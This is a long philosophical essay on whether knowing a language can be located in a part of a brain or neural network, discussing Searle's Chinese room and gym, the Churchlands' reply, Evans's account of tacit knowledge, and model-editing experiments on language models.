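# Whether knowing a language can be located in part of a brain or a neural network

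## What does it mean to say that no neuron knows English?

In *Could a Machine Think?*, published in *Scientific American* in January 1990, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does." They made the remark in passing, in an exchange with the philosopher John Searle, who thought a computer could not understand anything just by running a program. The remark also bears on the wider question of whether knowing a language is located in some part of a brain or network. Neurologists have long asked this about the brain. Since the arrival of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers have also asked it about artificial networks, whose inner workings they can examine directly.

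### The room, the gym and the mill

Searle's side of the exchange rests on the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. The rules identify the symbols only by shape and tell him which to put next to which. People outside hand in symbols that, unknown to him, are questions, and he follows the rules to hand back answers as good as a native speaker's. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, his half of the 1990 exchange, one question is about his favourite colour, and he replies that he likes blue but also likes green a lot, with no idea that the reply concerns colours. A computer running the same program would do only what he does, so he concludes that it would not understand Chinese by running the program either.

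Searle first published the Chinese room argument in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he was arguing against the claim that certain story-reading programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood the sentences they responded to. Writers on today's models still use the argument. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the room as the classic argument, but objects in a footnote that casting a language with 1.3 billion native speakers as the unintelligible one is tendentious.

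The Chinese room represents a computer that follows explicit rules one step at a time. By 1990 a rival design was drawing attention, in which networks of many simple elements work at once, loosely as brain cells do. The Churchlands had hopes for these networks, so Searle moved the story to a Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English and who carry out the operations of the elements and connections in such a network. With the right adjustments, the men together produce correct answers to Chinese questions, though none of them speaks a word of Chinese. Searle adds that the system as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean either.

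The sentence about neurons is the Churchlands' reply to Searle's gym. They had already agreed with him that the room does not understand Chinese, and they expected little from rule-following AI. But they thought it irrelevant that no man in the gym understands Chinese, because no cell in a brain understands a language either, yet brains do. They also objected that the gym was too small. By their count, a brain has 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with over 10<sup>3</sup> connections each, so Searle would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) gives similar figures of 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>) connections. The Churchlands held that if someone built a gym at that scale, with every pathway copied faithfully from the human case, the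 default assumption should be that it would think.

They were attacking a test that readers of such stories easily apply without noticing. The reader looks inside the system for the part that understands and, if there is none, concludes that the whole system does not understand. This is the part-to-whole inference, and whether it is ever a good one is a separate question. But Searle's gym does not rest on this inference alone. His main premise is that computation only shuffles symbols by their form, and that this cannot supply meaning however many people do the shuffling. One of the stock objections to the room that his article lists is that the man inside is like a single neuron, which cannot understand by itself but contributes to a whole that does. Philosophers call this objection the systems reply.

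Leibniz used this test long before the gym, in the *Monadology*, which he began in 1714. He asks the reader to imagine a machine that can think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz was writing about perception, not language, and Lodge, in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, points out that the mill adds no premise to the argument and only makes vivid what a mechanical explanation has to work with. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and so not to any machine. Searle rejects this conclusion, since he thinks that brains are biological machines and that they think.

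The closest precursor to the gym is a Soviet science-fiction story, *The Game*, by A. Dneprov (1961). A Professor Zarubin seats 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium and has them pass binary numbers to one another for four hours by fixed rules. The next day he tells them that they were simulating a Soviet computer, the Ural, and translated a sentence into Russian from Portuguese, a language none of them knows. The Ukrainian delegates had held the grammatical rules and the Russian delegates the dictionary. One listener, Anton Golovin, then makes the Churchlands' point 29 years before they did. He objects that nobody said each neuron has thoughts of its own, since a thought is the joint product of many. Zarubin answers that in that case the air over the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" of which the machine's own elements knew nothing, and Golovin sits down. I think most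 readers will feel that he gave up too soon, because Zarubin makes the idea sound silly but offers no reason to believe it false.

### What the parts of a network do

AI papers often call the elements of an artificial network "neurons", which makes the Churchlands' sentence ambiguous when applied to machines. Calling the artificial element a "unit" and keeping "neuron" for the brain cell avoids this.

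A neuron receives signals from other neurons and sends out electrical pulses at a rate that depends on those signals. The lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* describe a unit in a neural network as doing arithmetic: it multiplies each input by a number called the connection's weight, adds up the results and another number called the bias, and applies a fixed function *f* to the total.

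$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

According to Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the most common *f* turns any negative total into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. For example, a unit with inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 2 and −3, and a bias of 0.2 has a total of 2 − 1.5 + 0.2, so it outputs 0.7. If the second weight were −5, the total would be −0.3 and the unit would output 0. Nothing in this arithmetic looks like English or anything else one might know.

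Networks have their units arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the data, each later layer works on the outputs of the one before, and the last gives the result. In the simple three-layer network that Churchland and Churchland describe, a pattern of activity across the input units produces a different pattern across the middle layer, which produces another across the output units. The weights together determine which output each input produces. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network gives the desired outputs for a set of examples, and nobody has to be able to state the rule that connects inputs to outputs. What the network has learned is then stored in its weights, usually spread over many of them.

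Present-day models have up to billions of weights, and their usual layout, the transformer, is more elaborate than anything the Churchlands had in front of them. Matthew Brown, in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), nevertheless argues that the changes matter little to the philosophy, because these systems still consist of layers of simple elements with weights between them. (Paul Churchland chaired Brown's dissertation committee, as Brown discloses.)

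A language model is a network that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and predicts again. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a toy model with four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for". The model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". In training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts all the weights to make that token more probable.

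The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, measured in nats. For a whole text, it is the average over the tokens. If "all" was the right word, the toy model's loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82 nats; if "that" was right, it is −ln 0.08, about 2.53 nats. A rise of one nat divides the typical probability of the right token by about 2.7. So if tampering with a model raises its loss on French text from 2 nats to 3, the typical probability of the right French token falls from about 0.14 to about 0.05. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

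In an ablation, researchers deliberately switch off chosen units or weights in a model, often by setting them to zero, and measure what the network can no longer do. Strokes and injuries do something similar to brains, but far less precisely. *The Game* includes an accidental ablation. A student from Saratov, dizzy and fed up, walks out before the end, the narrator passes the numbers to the next person along, and the last word of the translation comes out as "ekkedt" instead of "effort". The translation depended on her even though she did not know the Portuguese for "effort".

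One ablation is weak evidence that a part has a special function. Suppose that damage to part A of a model ruins its French and spares its English. A may serve French, or French may simply be more fragile, so that damage almost anywhere would have harmed it first. Researchers would therefore like to find a double dissociation, in which damage to A harms only French and damage to another part, B, harms only English. Fragility alone cannot explain both results.

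### Four things that "located in" can mean

If researchers find the double dissociation, whether they have located French in part A depends on what "located in" means. People use the phrase for at least four different relations between a part and an ability. The example of a music box that plays "Greensleeves" is enough to distinguish them.

The label on the music box's lid *carries information about* the tune, because anyone who reads it can tell what the box will play, but the box would play the same tune without it. The box *needs* the spring to play at all, but the spring carries no information about "Greensleeves" and would drive any other tune just as well.

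The cylinder, with its pattern of pins, is *enough for* the tune. If you move it into another music box of the same make that used to play something else, that box will play "Greensleeves". But the cylinder can't play the tune without a box. Similarly, when an experimenter finds that a part is enough for some ability, this nearly always means that it is enough when it sits in a working machine.

The whole music box plays the tune, and no single part of it does. The cylinder carries information about the tune, the box needs it, and putting it in another box is enough to make that box play the same tune. Establishing all of this would still not show that the cylinder itself plays music.

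Claims about English divide in the same way. If a neuron fires more for English speech than for French, it carries information about which language is being spoken. If damage to a patch of the brain leaves someone unable to follow English, that person needs the patch to understand English. If switching on a few units turns a model's output from French to English, those units are enough to switch languages in a model that could already write both. Saying that the neuron, the patch or the group of units itself understands English makes a further claim of a different kind. It would mean that this part is the bearer of the ability, as the box is the bearer of the tune.

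The Churchlands deny only that a neuron understands English. They could be right even if a neuron carried information about English, was necessary for someone's English, or could bring an English word to mind just by firing. So finding a cell or a unit with a special role in English would not refute them, and they give no reason to expect such searches to fail. Their other claim, that the whole brain does understand English, goes further and needs its own defence, since one might think that people understand English but brains do not.

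## If no part understands, does it follow that the whole does not?

Written out in full, the part-to-whole inference goes like this:

1. A system consists entirely of certain elementary parts, such as neurons, units or men in a gym.
2. None of these parts understands a given language.
3. If none of a system's elementary parts understands a language, the system does not understand it either.
4. So the system does not understand the language.

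The fourth line follows from the first three. People who argue this way usually state the second line and leave the third unsaid, but the third is false. A human brain consists of neurons and other cells, none of which understands English. If line 3 were true, no brain would understand English, but many brains do.

The same argument applies to a person if, as some philosophers would say, people understand English and brains do not, because a person also consists of cells that know no English. To save line 3, these philosophers would have to deny line 1 for human beings and say that a person has some further part, such as a soul, that does the understanding. Leibniz's answer was close to this. Searle can't give that answer, because he thinks that people are biological machines.

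The word "elementary" limits the Churchlands' claim to single neurons. The claim would be false if it covered parts of any size, because a brain minus one neuron is a part of the whole brain and would understand English about as well as the whole does.

The inference from parts to whole is valid for some properties but not others. If no page of a book mentions whales, the book doesn't mention them either, but a book can take a week to read even if no page takes more than three minutes. Anyone who argues that a system doesn't understand because none of its parts do has to show that understanding is a property of the first kind. It isn't in humans, who everyone agrees can understand, because a person understands a language even though no part of the brain does.

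Line 3 leads to a regress, though it is still tempting because looking for the part that understands feels like looking for an explanation. When a person understands a sentence, it seems that something in the head must grasp it. Philosophers call this something a homunculus, or little man. If every system that understands English needs a part that understands English, the homunculus needs a smaller one inside it, which needs a smaller one still. In a brain of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each of these parts must be at least one neuron smaller than the last, so the series reaches a single neuron in fewer than 10<sup>11</sup> steps and then has to continue among the molecules. If it stops at something that understands English without containing a part that does, the rule is false, and the whole brain could also understand English without such a part. If it never stops at such a thing, nobody understands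 English. Leibniz escapes the regress because his simple substances have no parts. Anyone who thinks that a body of cells can understand has to accept that understanding comes, at some stage, from parts that lack it.

### From the man to the room, and from the gym to the network

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland points out that Searle's original Chinese room argument moves from a premise about the man to a conclusion about the whole system. He compares this with concluding that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because its cleaner never has. Copeland claims only that the man's ignorance does not settle whether the system understands Chinese, and he himself thinks that Schank's story-reading program, Searle's first target, understood nothing.

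Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, objects to a later version of the example, in which the employee has no taxable assets in Japan. He says that company law creates companies so that they can hold assets in place of individuals, and that nothing like this is true of the room. This is a fair complaint about the example, but the inference is still invalid, because the brain is a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

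Searle's gym argument has two steps. He infers that the gym as a whole does not understand because the men in it do not, and then that the network the gym simulates does not understand either. The first step repeats the mistake in the room argument. Copeland answers the second with Searle's own warnings about simulation. Searle insists that nobody can digest a pizza by running a computer simulation of digestion, so a simulation can lack a property of the thing it simulates. The gym could therefore lack understanding even if the network has it, so the gym's lack of understanding does not show that the network lacks it too.

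Searle has an answer to this, and Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, states it more clearly than Searle did. Searle's target is strong AI, the view that running the right program is enough for having a mind, whatever the hardware. On that view, if one physical system runs the program without understanding, every other system that runs it must also fail to understand. A believer in strong AI therefore has to accept the step from the gym to the network, provided that the gym really runs the same computation. Copeland agrees about sufficiently exact simulations, but doubts that men handing each other tokens could simulate a network with perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> connections. Searle's answer also doesn't support the first step, because he still needs a complete running of the program that fails to understand, and the man is only one component of the room.

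The men in the gym seem to differ from neurons in a way that might matter, because they are conscious and each can say that he understands no Chinese and can't see anything in the hall that does. David Cole addressed this in a 1984 thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He imagines that every neuron in his brain is conscious, and aware of being doused with neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, and of squirting them at its neighbours. These neurons know no English and would find it implausible that their squirting produces somebody who does, but they would be wrong. Even if every one of them thought in Chinese, Cole would still speak English and know no Chinese. So a man in the gym may be right about himself, but he is no better placed to judge the gym than one of these neurons is to judge Cole. This doesn't show that the gym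 understands Chinese, and Cole himself concludes that we shouldn't trust intuitions of this sort.

### What Searle's argument rests on

Searle can accept what the Churchlands say about neurons and brains. In his 1980 replies to critics, which Copeland cites, he was happy to say that his brain understands English, and compared denying it to denying that his stomach digests pizza. He also has his own account of how a whole can have properties its parts lack. Willard's *Non-Reductive and Non-Eliminative Physicalism?* quotes a passage in which Searle compares consciousness to the liquidity of water. No single H<sub>2</sub>O molecule is liquid, but a great many of them rolling around on one another are.

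McGinn, in *Searle on Mind and Brain*, thinks the comparison between minds and liquids is exactly wrong, because physics and chemistry explain how molecules make up a liquid, but nobody can explain how neurons make up a mind. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that a whole can't understand if none of its parts do. McGinn himself accepts that people have minds, even though nobody can explain how their brains produce them.

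When the Churchlands suggested that a large enough gym might have mental features that its members lack, Searle granted the possibility and added that "it has nothing to do with computation". If a huge gym did come to think, he would put this down to its physical causes, as he does with the brain. His quarrel is with the idea that the program alone would be enough. He argues against it from three premises, which he calls axioms, and none of them mentions parts. Slightly reworded, they are:

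1. A computer program deals only with the form of symbols (syntax).
2. A human mind has thoughts that are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself does not amount to semantics and is not enough to produce it.

It follows, he says, that a program by itself does not amount to a mind and is not enough to produce one.

The argument depends most on its third premise. Searle calls it a logical truth, and he tries to show that denying it leads to nonsense. He imagines that the man in the room gets bored and decides to read the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking in at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Searle asks which of these meanings the system is giving off. He thinks that the symbols fit any number of interpretations and have no meaning of their own. But he doesn't give a chess reading. One that turned a month of sensible Chinese conversation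 into a month of sensible chess would probably have to be invented move by move after the fact, and it is not obvious that it would be as good as the Chinese reading.

His other support for the premise is the room itself, and here he does sometimes rely on the part-to-whole inference. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines a man working an elaborate set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse (a junction between neurons) in a Chinese speaker's brain. He says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and he calls it absurd to suppose that together they might. But a list of the parts of a Chinese speaker's brain would make understanding seem just as unlikely. Searle also argues that the man could do all the work of the pipes in his imagination, and this is his main answer to the systems reply.

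### The man who memorises the program

Searle asks his critics to imagine that the man memorizes the rule book and all the symbols, and does every calculation in his head. He can then work outdoors, and the whole system is inside him. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle argues that the system therefore can't either, since it is only a part of him.

The Churchlands' sentence doesn't answer this argument. The brain shows that a whole can have an ability its parts lack, but Searle now argues that because the man as a whole lacks an ability, a part of him lacks it too. To refute that, a critic needs an example of a part that can do something the whole cannot.

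Copeland points out that Searle relies on the general principle that if someone cannot do a thing, no part of them can do it. Searle never argues for this principle. In Copeland's counterexample, AI researchers kidnap a man, wire him up to a keyboard and screen, and imprint a program on a small patch of his brain without damaging it. The program proves theorems in tense logic, a branch of logic that deals with time. The man cannot understand the proofs on the screen or prove the theorems himself, even though a part of him can prove them.

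Damper finds this story wildly implausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a less fanciful case that Copeland offered in 2002, in which parts of the brain solve the tensor equations that let people catch cricket balls, though most cricketers could not solve one on paper. But Searle would deny that anything in a cricketer's head solves equations in the sense that a mathematician does. This objection is weaker against the kidnapping story because the proofs appear on the screen, although Searle could still say that the patch of brain only shuffles symbols.

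In passages reproduced in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply*, Ned Block answers more directly that memorising the other components of the system does not get rid of them. The man used to copy symbols from one scrap of paper to another, and now he copies them from one imagined scrap to another. According to the systems reply, his body then contains two systems. One speaks English and, by following the rules, runs the other, which speaks Chinese and has thoughts the man is not aware of.

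Block imagines the task as a nine-to-five job. During working hours the man follows the program, except when he checks his watch. If somebody speaks to him in English, he asks them in Chinese to speak Chinese. At five o'clock he stops, and from then on Chinese means nothing to him. Searle infers that because the man is not aware of any Chinese thoughts, there are none. Block calls the inference invalid, since in real cases of multiple personality one personality is often unaware of the others.

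Searle had anticipated the idea of two systems, and he replies that they are not remotely alike. He says the English system knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only which squiggle follows which. He also objects that if inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too.

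Searle's point about the stomach is good, and anyone who says that the system understands needs to explain which programs count as understanding and why. His point about hamburgers is weaker than it looks. He credits the Chinese system only with what the man knows about the symbols, but whether the system knows more than the man is the question in dispute.

Harnad nevertheless calls the memorising version "decisive". He thinks it ad hoc to suppose that learning a lot of meaningless symbols by heart would create a second mind in the man's head. He takes understanding a language to be a conscious state, which a person can truthfully report having or lacking. That justifies taking the man's word that he doesn't understand Chinese, but not his word on whether a second mind in his head does, because nobody can directly observe another's conscious states. Harnad concedes that the Chinese room argument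 "is not a proof", though he thinks it makes the only plausible prediction from what is known.

### Who is begging the question?

Searle accuses his critics of begging the question, since they insist without argument that the system must understand Chinese. Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, agrees, and distinguishes two versions of the systems reply. In one, the man understands Chinese. In the other, he does not but the room does. The only reason offered for either is that the formal operations match those inside a native speaker, and whether formal operations are enough for understanding is what is in dispute. But Shaffer argues that Searle begs the question too. Searle goes from "the man does not understand" to "syntax is not enough for meaning", and he can't simply assume that the second follows from the first.

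Whether the systems reply begs the question depends on how much its supporters claim. If they say that the system does understand Chinese, they need an argument, and the story of the room does not provide one. If they say only that Searle has not ruled it out, they just need to point to the gap in his reasoning. Copeland takes the second position and calls it the "logical reply" to distinguish it from the systems reply. Damper sees little point in the distinction, because he reads the systems reply as saying only that the understanding *could* lie in the system as a whole. If his reading is right, supporters of the systems reply are not begging the question either.

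Shaffer's own version also claims only a possibility. He describes a world like ours, except perhaps for one law of nature by which meaning emerges from any rich enough system of syntax, much as liquidity emerges from molecules. If such a world is possible, he says, the man's failure to understand does not prove that syntax is never enough. Searle could answer that in such a world the law supplies the meaning, so syntax *by itself* is still not enough. Shaffer's argument is stronger against the room argument than against the third axiom.

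The Churchlands had objected that that axiom already carries 90 per cent of the weight of the conclusion, and they made up a parallel argument to show how little it proves: Electricity and magnetism are forces. The essential property of light is luminance. Forces by themselves do not amount to luminance and are not enough to produce it. Therefore electricity and magnetism do not amount to light and are not enough to produce it.

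The Churchlands imagine a critic challenging the physicist James Clerk Maxwell soon after 1864, when he suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic describes a man pumping a magnet up and down in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory, the magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be full of light, but it stays pitch-black. Maxwell was still right. The magnet does send out waves of the same kind as light, but their frequency is too low by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. At one stroke per second, each wave would be 300,000 kilometres long, and no human eye could detect it. The critic assumes that what he cannot see or imagine is not there. The Churchlands think Searle makes the same mistake when he looks into the Chinese room, finds no meaning there and concludes that symbol manipulation could never produce any.

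Searle replies that the cases differ. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and physicists could investigate whether those include light. Symbols, considered purely as symbols, can only bring about the next step of the program, so there is nothing further to discover. If the Churchlands mean the physical machine that runs the program, they have changed the subject, because according to strong AI the machine's physical make-up doesn't matter.

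This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that abstract symbols can produce a mind, but probably nobody does. According to Damper, the philosopher John Haugeland answered that a program has to run on something physical to be a program, and that AI is a proposal about what kind of causal powers a mind needs. If so, research could still show whether the proposal is right, as it did for light. The luminous room shows that a premise can seem just as obvious as Searle's and still be false. This doesn't prove his premise false, but it is a problem for someone who presents that premise as a plain logical truth.

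Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, and none of this was meant to show that it does. They also agree that a machine could pass for human in conversation without having a mind, and that what goes on inside it matters. They doubted rule-following AI because of its record. Its programs took far longer than an animal's visual system to recognise objects, even though signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. Their comparison with Maxwell's dark room fits a little awkwardly with their verdict on the Chinese room. The dark room does contain feeble light, so a strict parallel would credit the Chinese room with feeble understanding, which they don't do.

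### What the finding is worth as evidence

The part-to-whole inference fails as a proof, but one might still feel that finding no part that understands counts a little against the whole. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows when it would. Let *U* stand for "the whole system understands the language" and *N* for "none of its elementary parts does". The probability of *U* once *N* is known is

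$$P(U \mid N) = \frac{P(N \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(N \mid U)\,P(U) + P(N \mid \text{not-}U)\,P(\text{not-}U)}$$

Here *P*(*N* | *U*) is the probability of finding no part that understands if the whole does understand, and *P*(*N* | not-*U*) is the probability of finding none if it does not. Suppose that someone starts by giving a system a 30 per cent chance of understanding English, and thinks that *N* has a probability of 0.99 either way. The new probability is

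$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.3}{0.99 \times 0.3 + 0.99 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.297}{0.99} = 0.3$$

so it stays at 30 per cent. The 0.99 cancels out, and any other figure would do the same as long as it was the same in both places.

*N*, the absence of any elementary part that understands, is evidence against understanding only if it is less likely in a system that understands than in one that does not. If half of all systems that understand a language had an elementary part that also understood it, and no other systems did, *N* would lower the probability of understanding from 30 per cent to 0.15/0.85, or about 18 per cent. But people are the only agreed examples of things that understand English, and none of their neurons understands it. Mills and stomachs, which do not understand English, have no such parts either. *N* is therefore close to certain whether or not a system understands, so it barely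 changes the probability of understanding.

Suppose someone gives a language model a 30 per cent chance of understanding English, learns that its units only do arithmetic, and drops to 5 per cent because no unit understands anything. They should go back to 30 per cent, but the Churchlands' sentence gives them no reason to go higher. When the Churchlands said that a gym with enough people in it would probably think, they were relying instead on all its pathways being faithful copies of those in a human brain.

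## What is it to know a language, and who or what knows it?

People who know English still know it when they are asleep, so knowing a language does not start and stop the way a headache does. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein makes the same point about chess. He asks whether someone knows how to play all the time or only while making a move, and remarks how strange it would be if knowing how to play took only a moment when a game takes so much longer.

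Wittgenstein also imagines a pupil continuing a series of numbers who suddenly exclaims that he can go on. Perhaps the formula for the series has just occurred to him. But it could also occur to someone with no idea how to apply it, so understanding the series can't consist in having the formula in mind. Wittgenstein thinks that "know" and "understand" work much like "can". On this account, someone who knows English can do many things, such as follow directions to the station or make a complaint.

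### An ability and its vehicle

Anthony Kenny, a philosopher who took up Wittgenstein's idea, separates an ability from its vehicle. *Concepts, Brains, and Behaviour* (2010) describes the vehicle as the underlying thing that accounts for someone's exercise of the ability. Elsewhere, Kenny gives the example of whisky, which can make people drunk because it contains alcohol. A chemist can extract and weigh the alcohol, but nobody can weigh the power to intoxicate or locate it in part of the glass. Kenny calls the brain the principal vehicle of the mind but denies that it is the mind. He counts mastery of language among the intellect's abilities and describes the intellect as a capacity of the living human being, the bodily person other people can see (Kenny 2013).

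If Kenny is right, a woman's knowledge of English is not literally located anywhere in her brain. One can still ask where its vehicle is, meaning the physical structure that gives her the ability, and this might be a small patch or most of the brain.

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that knowing a language can't be an ability, because a person can lose the ability and keep the knowledge. He imagined someone who loses all ability to speak and understand English and later regets it without any teaching. Chomsky said that this person knew English the whole time. Kenny answered that the person kept the ability to speak English and lost only the ability to exercise it, like a pianist in handcuffs. Chomsky thought that Kenny was giving the word "ability" a new meaning to save the theory.

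Chomsky has a point, because a brain injury is inside the speaker, unlike the handcuffs on the pianist. While the patient is silent, they behave just like someone who has lost English for good, and the difference between them is in the state of their brains. Kenny can say that one patient's vehicle is blocked and the other's is gone, but that is also a claim about what is inside the head.

### Evans's hundred sentences

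For Chomsky, to know a language is to be in an inner state that explains how one uses it. The state embodies rules that most speakers could not put into words, and philosophers call such knowledge tacit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* contrasts it with the ordinary knowledge of Ruth, an English speaker who knows that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois. Ruth can state that fact if asked, but probably not the rules by which she puts sentences together.

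The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that many different sets of rules can fit everything a speaker says. If the speaker can't state any of them, what makes it true that one set in particular guides the speaker? Budding (2025) takes up this problem for AI in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*.

Gareth Evans gave an answer in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), using a tiny made-up language. It has ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* stands for John, *b* for Harry, *F* for being bald and *G* for being happy, then *Fa* means that John is bald and *Gb* means that Harry is happy.

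A theory of this language could list what each sentence means, which takes 100 axioms. Another could use 21: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one for how a name and a predicate combine. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories. A speaker who uses all 100 sentences correctly fits both, so nobody could choose between them just by listening.

Evans thought that the speaker may nevertheless be built in one way and not the other. A speaker might have 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence, or a single state for each word. The state for "John" would help to explain how the speaker reacts to "John is bald", "John is happy" and the other eight sentences about John. If both kinds of speaker learn an eleventh name from the sentence "Mary is bald", the one with a state for each word can understand the nine other sentences about Mary at once, while the one with separate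 dispositions has to learn them one at a time.

They would also lose the language differently. If damage destroys the state for "John", the speaker loses all ten sentences containing that name at once and keeps the other 90. If it then destroys the state for "bald", the speaker loses nine more, since "John is bald" is already lost. If it instead destroys whatever combines names with predicates, the speaker loses all 100, even though the states for all 20 words are intact.

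For a speaker with 100 separate dispositions, losing all the sentences about John and no others would be a remarkable coincidence. If damage struck ten of the dispositions at random, the probability that it would hit exactly the ten sentences about some one person would be

$$\frac{10}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx \frac{10}{1.73 \times 10^{13}} \approx 6 \times 10^{-13}$$

which is less than one in a trillion. But real damage does not strike at random. If the ten separate dispositions for sentences about John happened to lie side by side, one small injury could destroy them all, and the result would look just like the loss of a single state. An investigator would therefore also want to know whether smaller injuries ever take away some of the sentences about John and leave the rest.

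None of this requires the language to be in one place. In the speaker with 21 states, no single state holds the language. The speaker needs the combining state for every sentence, but it would produce none without the states for the words. Even the state for "John" could extend over much of the brain and share many neurons with the state for "Harry", as long as it acts as a common cause for the ten sentences about John and damage can weaken it more than it weakens the state for "Harry". Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, describes Evans as holding that a satisfactory theory of meaning must be sensitive to the causal structure of the physical states behind the speaker's dispositions. So when a patient loses some sentences and keeps others, the pattern can show how their knowledge is organised, even if it shows little about where in the brain it is.

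Kenny identifies an ability by who has it and what they do when they use it. The two speakers can use the same 100 sentences, so he would say they have the same kind of ability with different vehicles. Evans would say the speakers differ in what they tacitly know. Kenny and Evans might agree on every fact about the two brains and still disagree about which of those facts to call "knowledge".

Evans thought that tacit knowledge was very different from ordinary belief. He compares a rat that has learned to avoid a food with a man who believes that the food is poisonous. The rat's state only makes it avoid the food, while the man's belief could also lead him to warn his family or feed the food to an enemy. Tacit knowledge of what "John" means is more like the rat's state, because it has only one use. Waights Hickman describes a contrasting view, cognitivism, on which knowing a language is genuine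 knowledge of facts that speakers can reason with even when they can't state it. If cognitivism is true, finding Evans's causal structure in a brain or a network would not be enough to show that anyone knows a language.

### Evans's test applied to a language model

The philosopher Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into three conditions for a network, and Budding applies them to language models. First, the network's inputs and outputs must mean something, which is easy to grant when they are sentences. Second, there must be a common cause for inputs that belong together, as in Evans's example. Third, these inputs must share some property that activates the common cause.

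Davies thought networks in which each item is spread over many units would fail this last condition. In such a network, "coffee" produces a slightly different pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee", so there may be no pattern that all inputs about coffee share. Budding thinks Davies asked for too much. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar patterns, and this may be enough for the same process to handle them.

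Budding's main evidence comes from an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They changed weights in one of its middle layers so that it would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The change mostly carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts mostly alone. If the model had memorised its sentences one by one, the change should have affected only the edited sentence. After a similar edit to make the model locate the tower in Berlin, it wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Evans's test predicts this result when many sentences have a common cause. However, the edits sometimes failed to carry over, and sometimes changed things they should not have.

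The common cause is harder to locate. Budding reports that when Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the work, edits in other places worked about as well as edits where Meng and colleagues had located the fact. An edit can therefore change what the model writes about the Eiffel Tower even if it isn't made where the model stored the original fact. The experiment is better evidence that the model's knowledge has a structure than that any of it is stored in a particular place. It also concerns facts about the world, and a model could have tacit knowledge of the tower's location without tacit knowledge of English grammar.

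### Does a brain understand English?

The Churchlands said that no neuron understands English but the whole brain does. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think it makes no sense to say that a brain understands English. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they accuse brain scientists and philosophers of a mereological fallacy, a mistake about parts and wholes. *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience* (Schaal, 2005) defines it as ascribing to the brain psychological concepts that only make sense when ascribed to whole animals. Bennett and Hacker accuse both the Churchlands and Searle of this fallacy, according to Metapsychology's review of *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*.

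Bennett and Hacker's objection comes from Wittgenstein's way of thinking about words. People learn to say that someone understands English based on what that person does, such as answering a question sensibly or laughing at a joke, and a brain does neither. Bennett and Hacker also object to the idea that the brain stores knowledge. A review of their book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions the biologist J. Z. Young, who wrote that the brain encodes knowledge just as books and computers record it. The comparison doesn't help Young much, since a book can record facts without knowing them.

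Margaret Boden had made a similar objection to Searle in 1988. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that people, not brains, understand English. She argues that attributing this understanding to the brain makes the category mistake of treating it as "the bearer, as opposed to the causal basis, of intelligence".

If Bennett, Hacker and Boden are right, the Churchlands should have written that no neuron in their brains understands English, although they themselves do. Their counterexample works just as well in this form, but the change affects their later point about a gym that faithfully copied every pathway in a human brain. Such a gym would copy the causal basis of somebody's English, but not the body or the years among other English speakers. Someone who thinks that the person, not the brain, knows English may think that the body and those years matter too.

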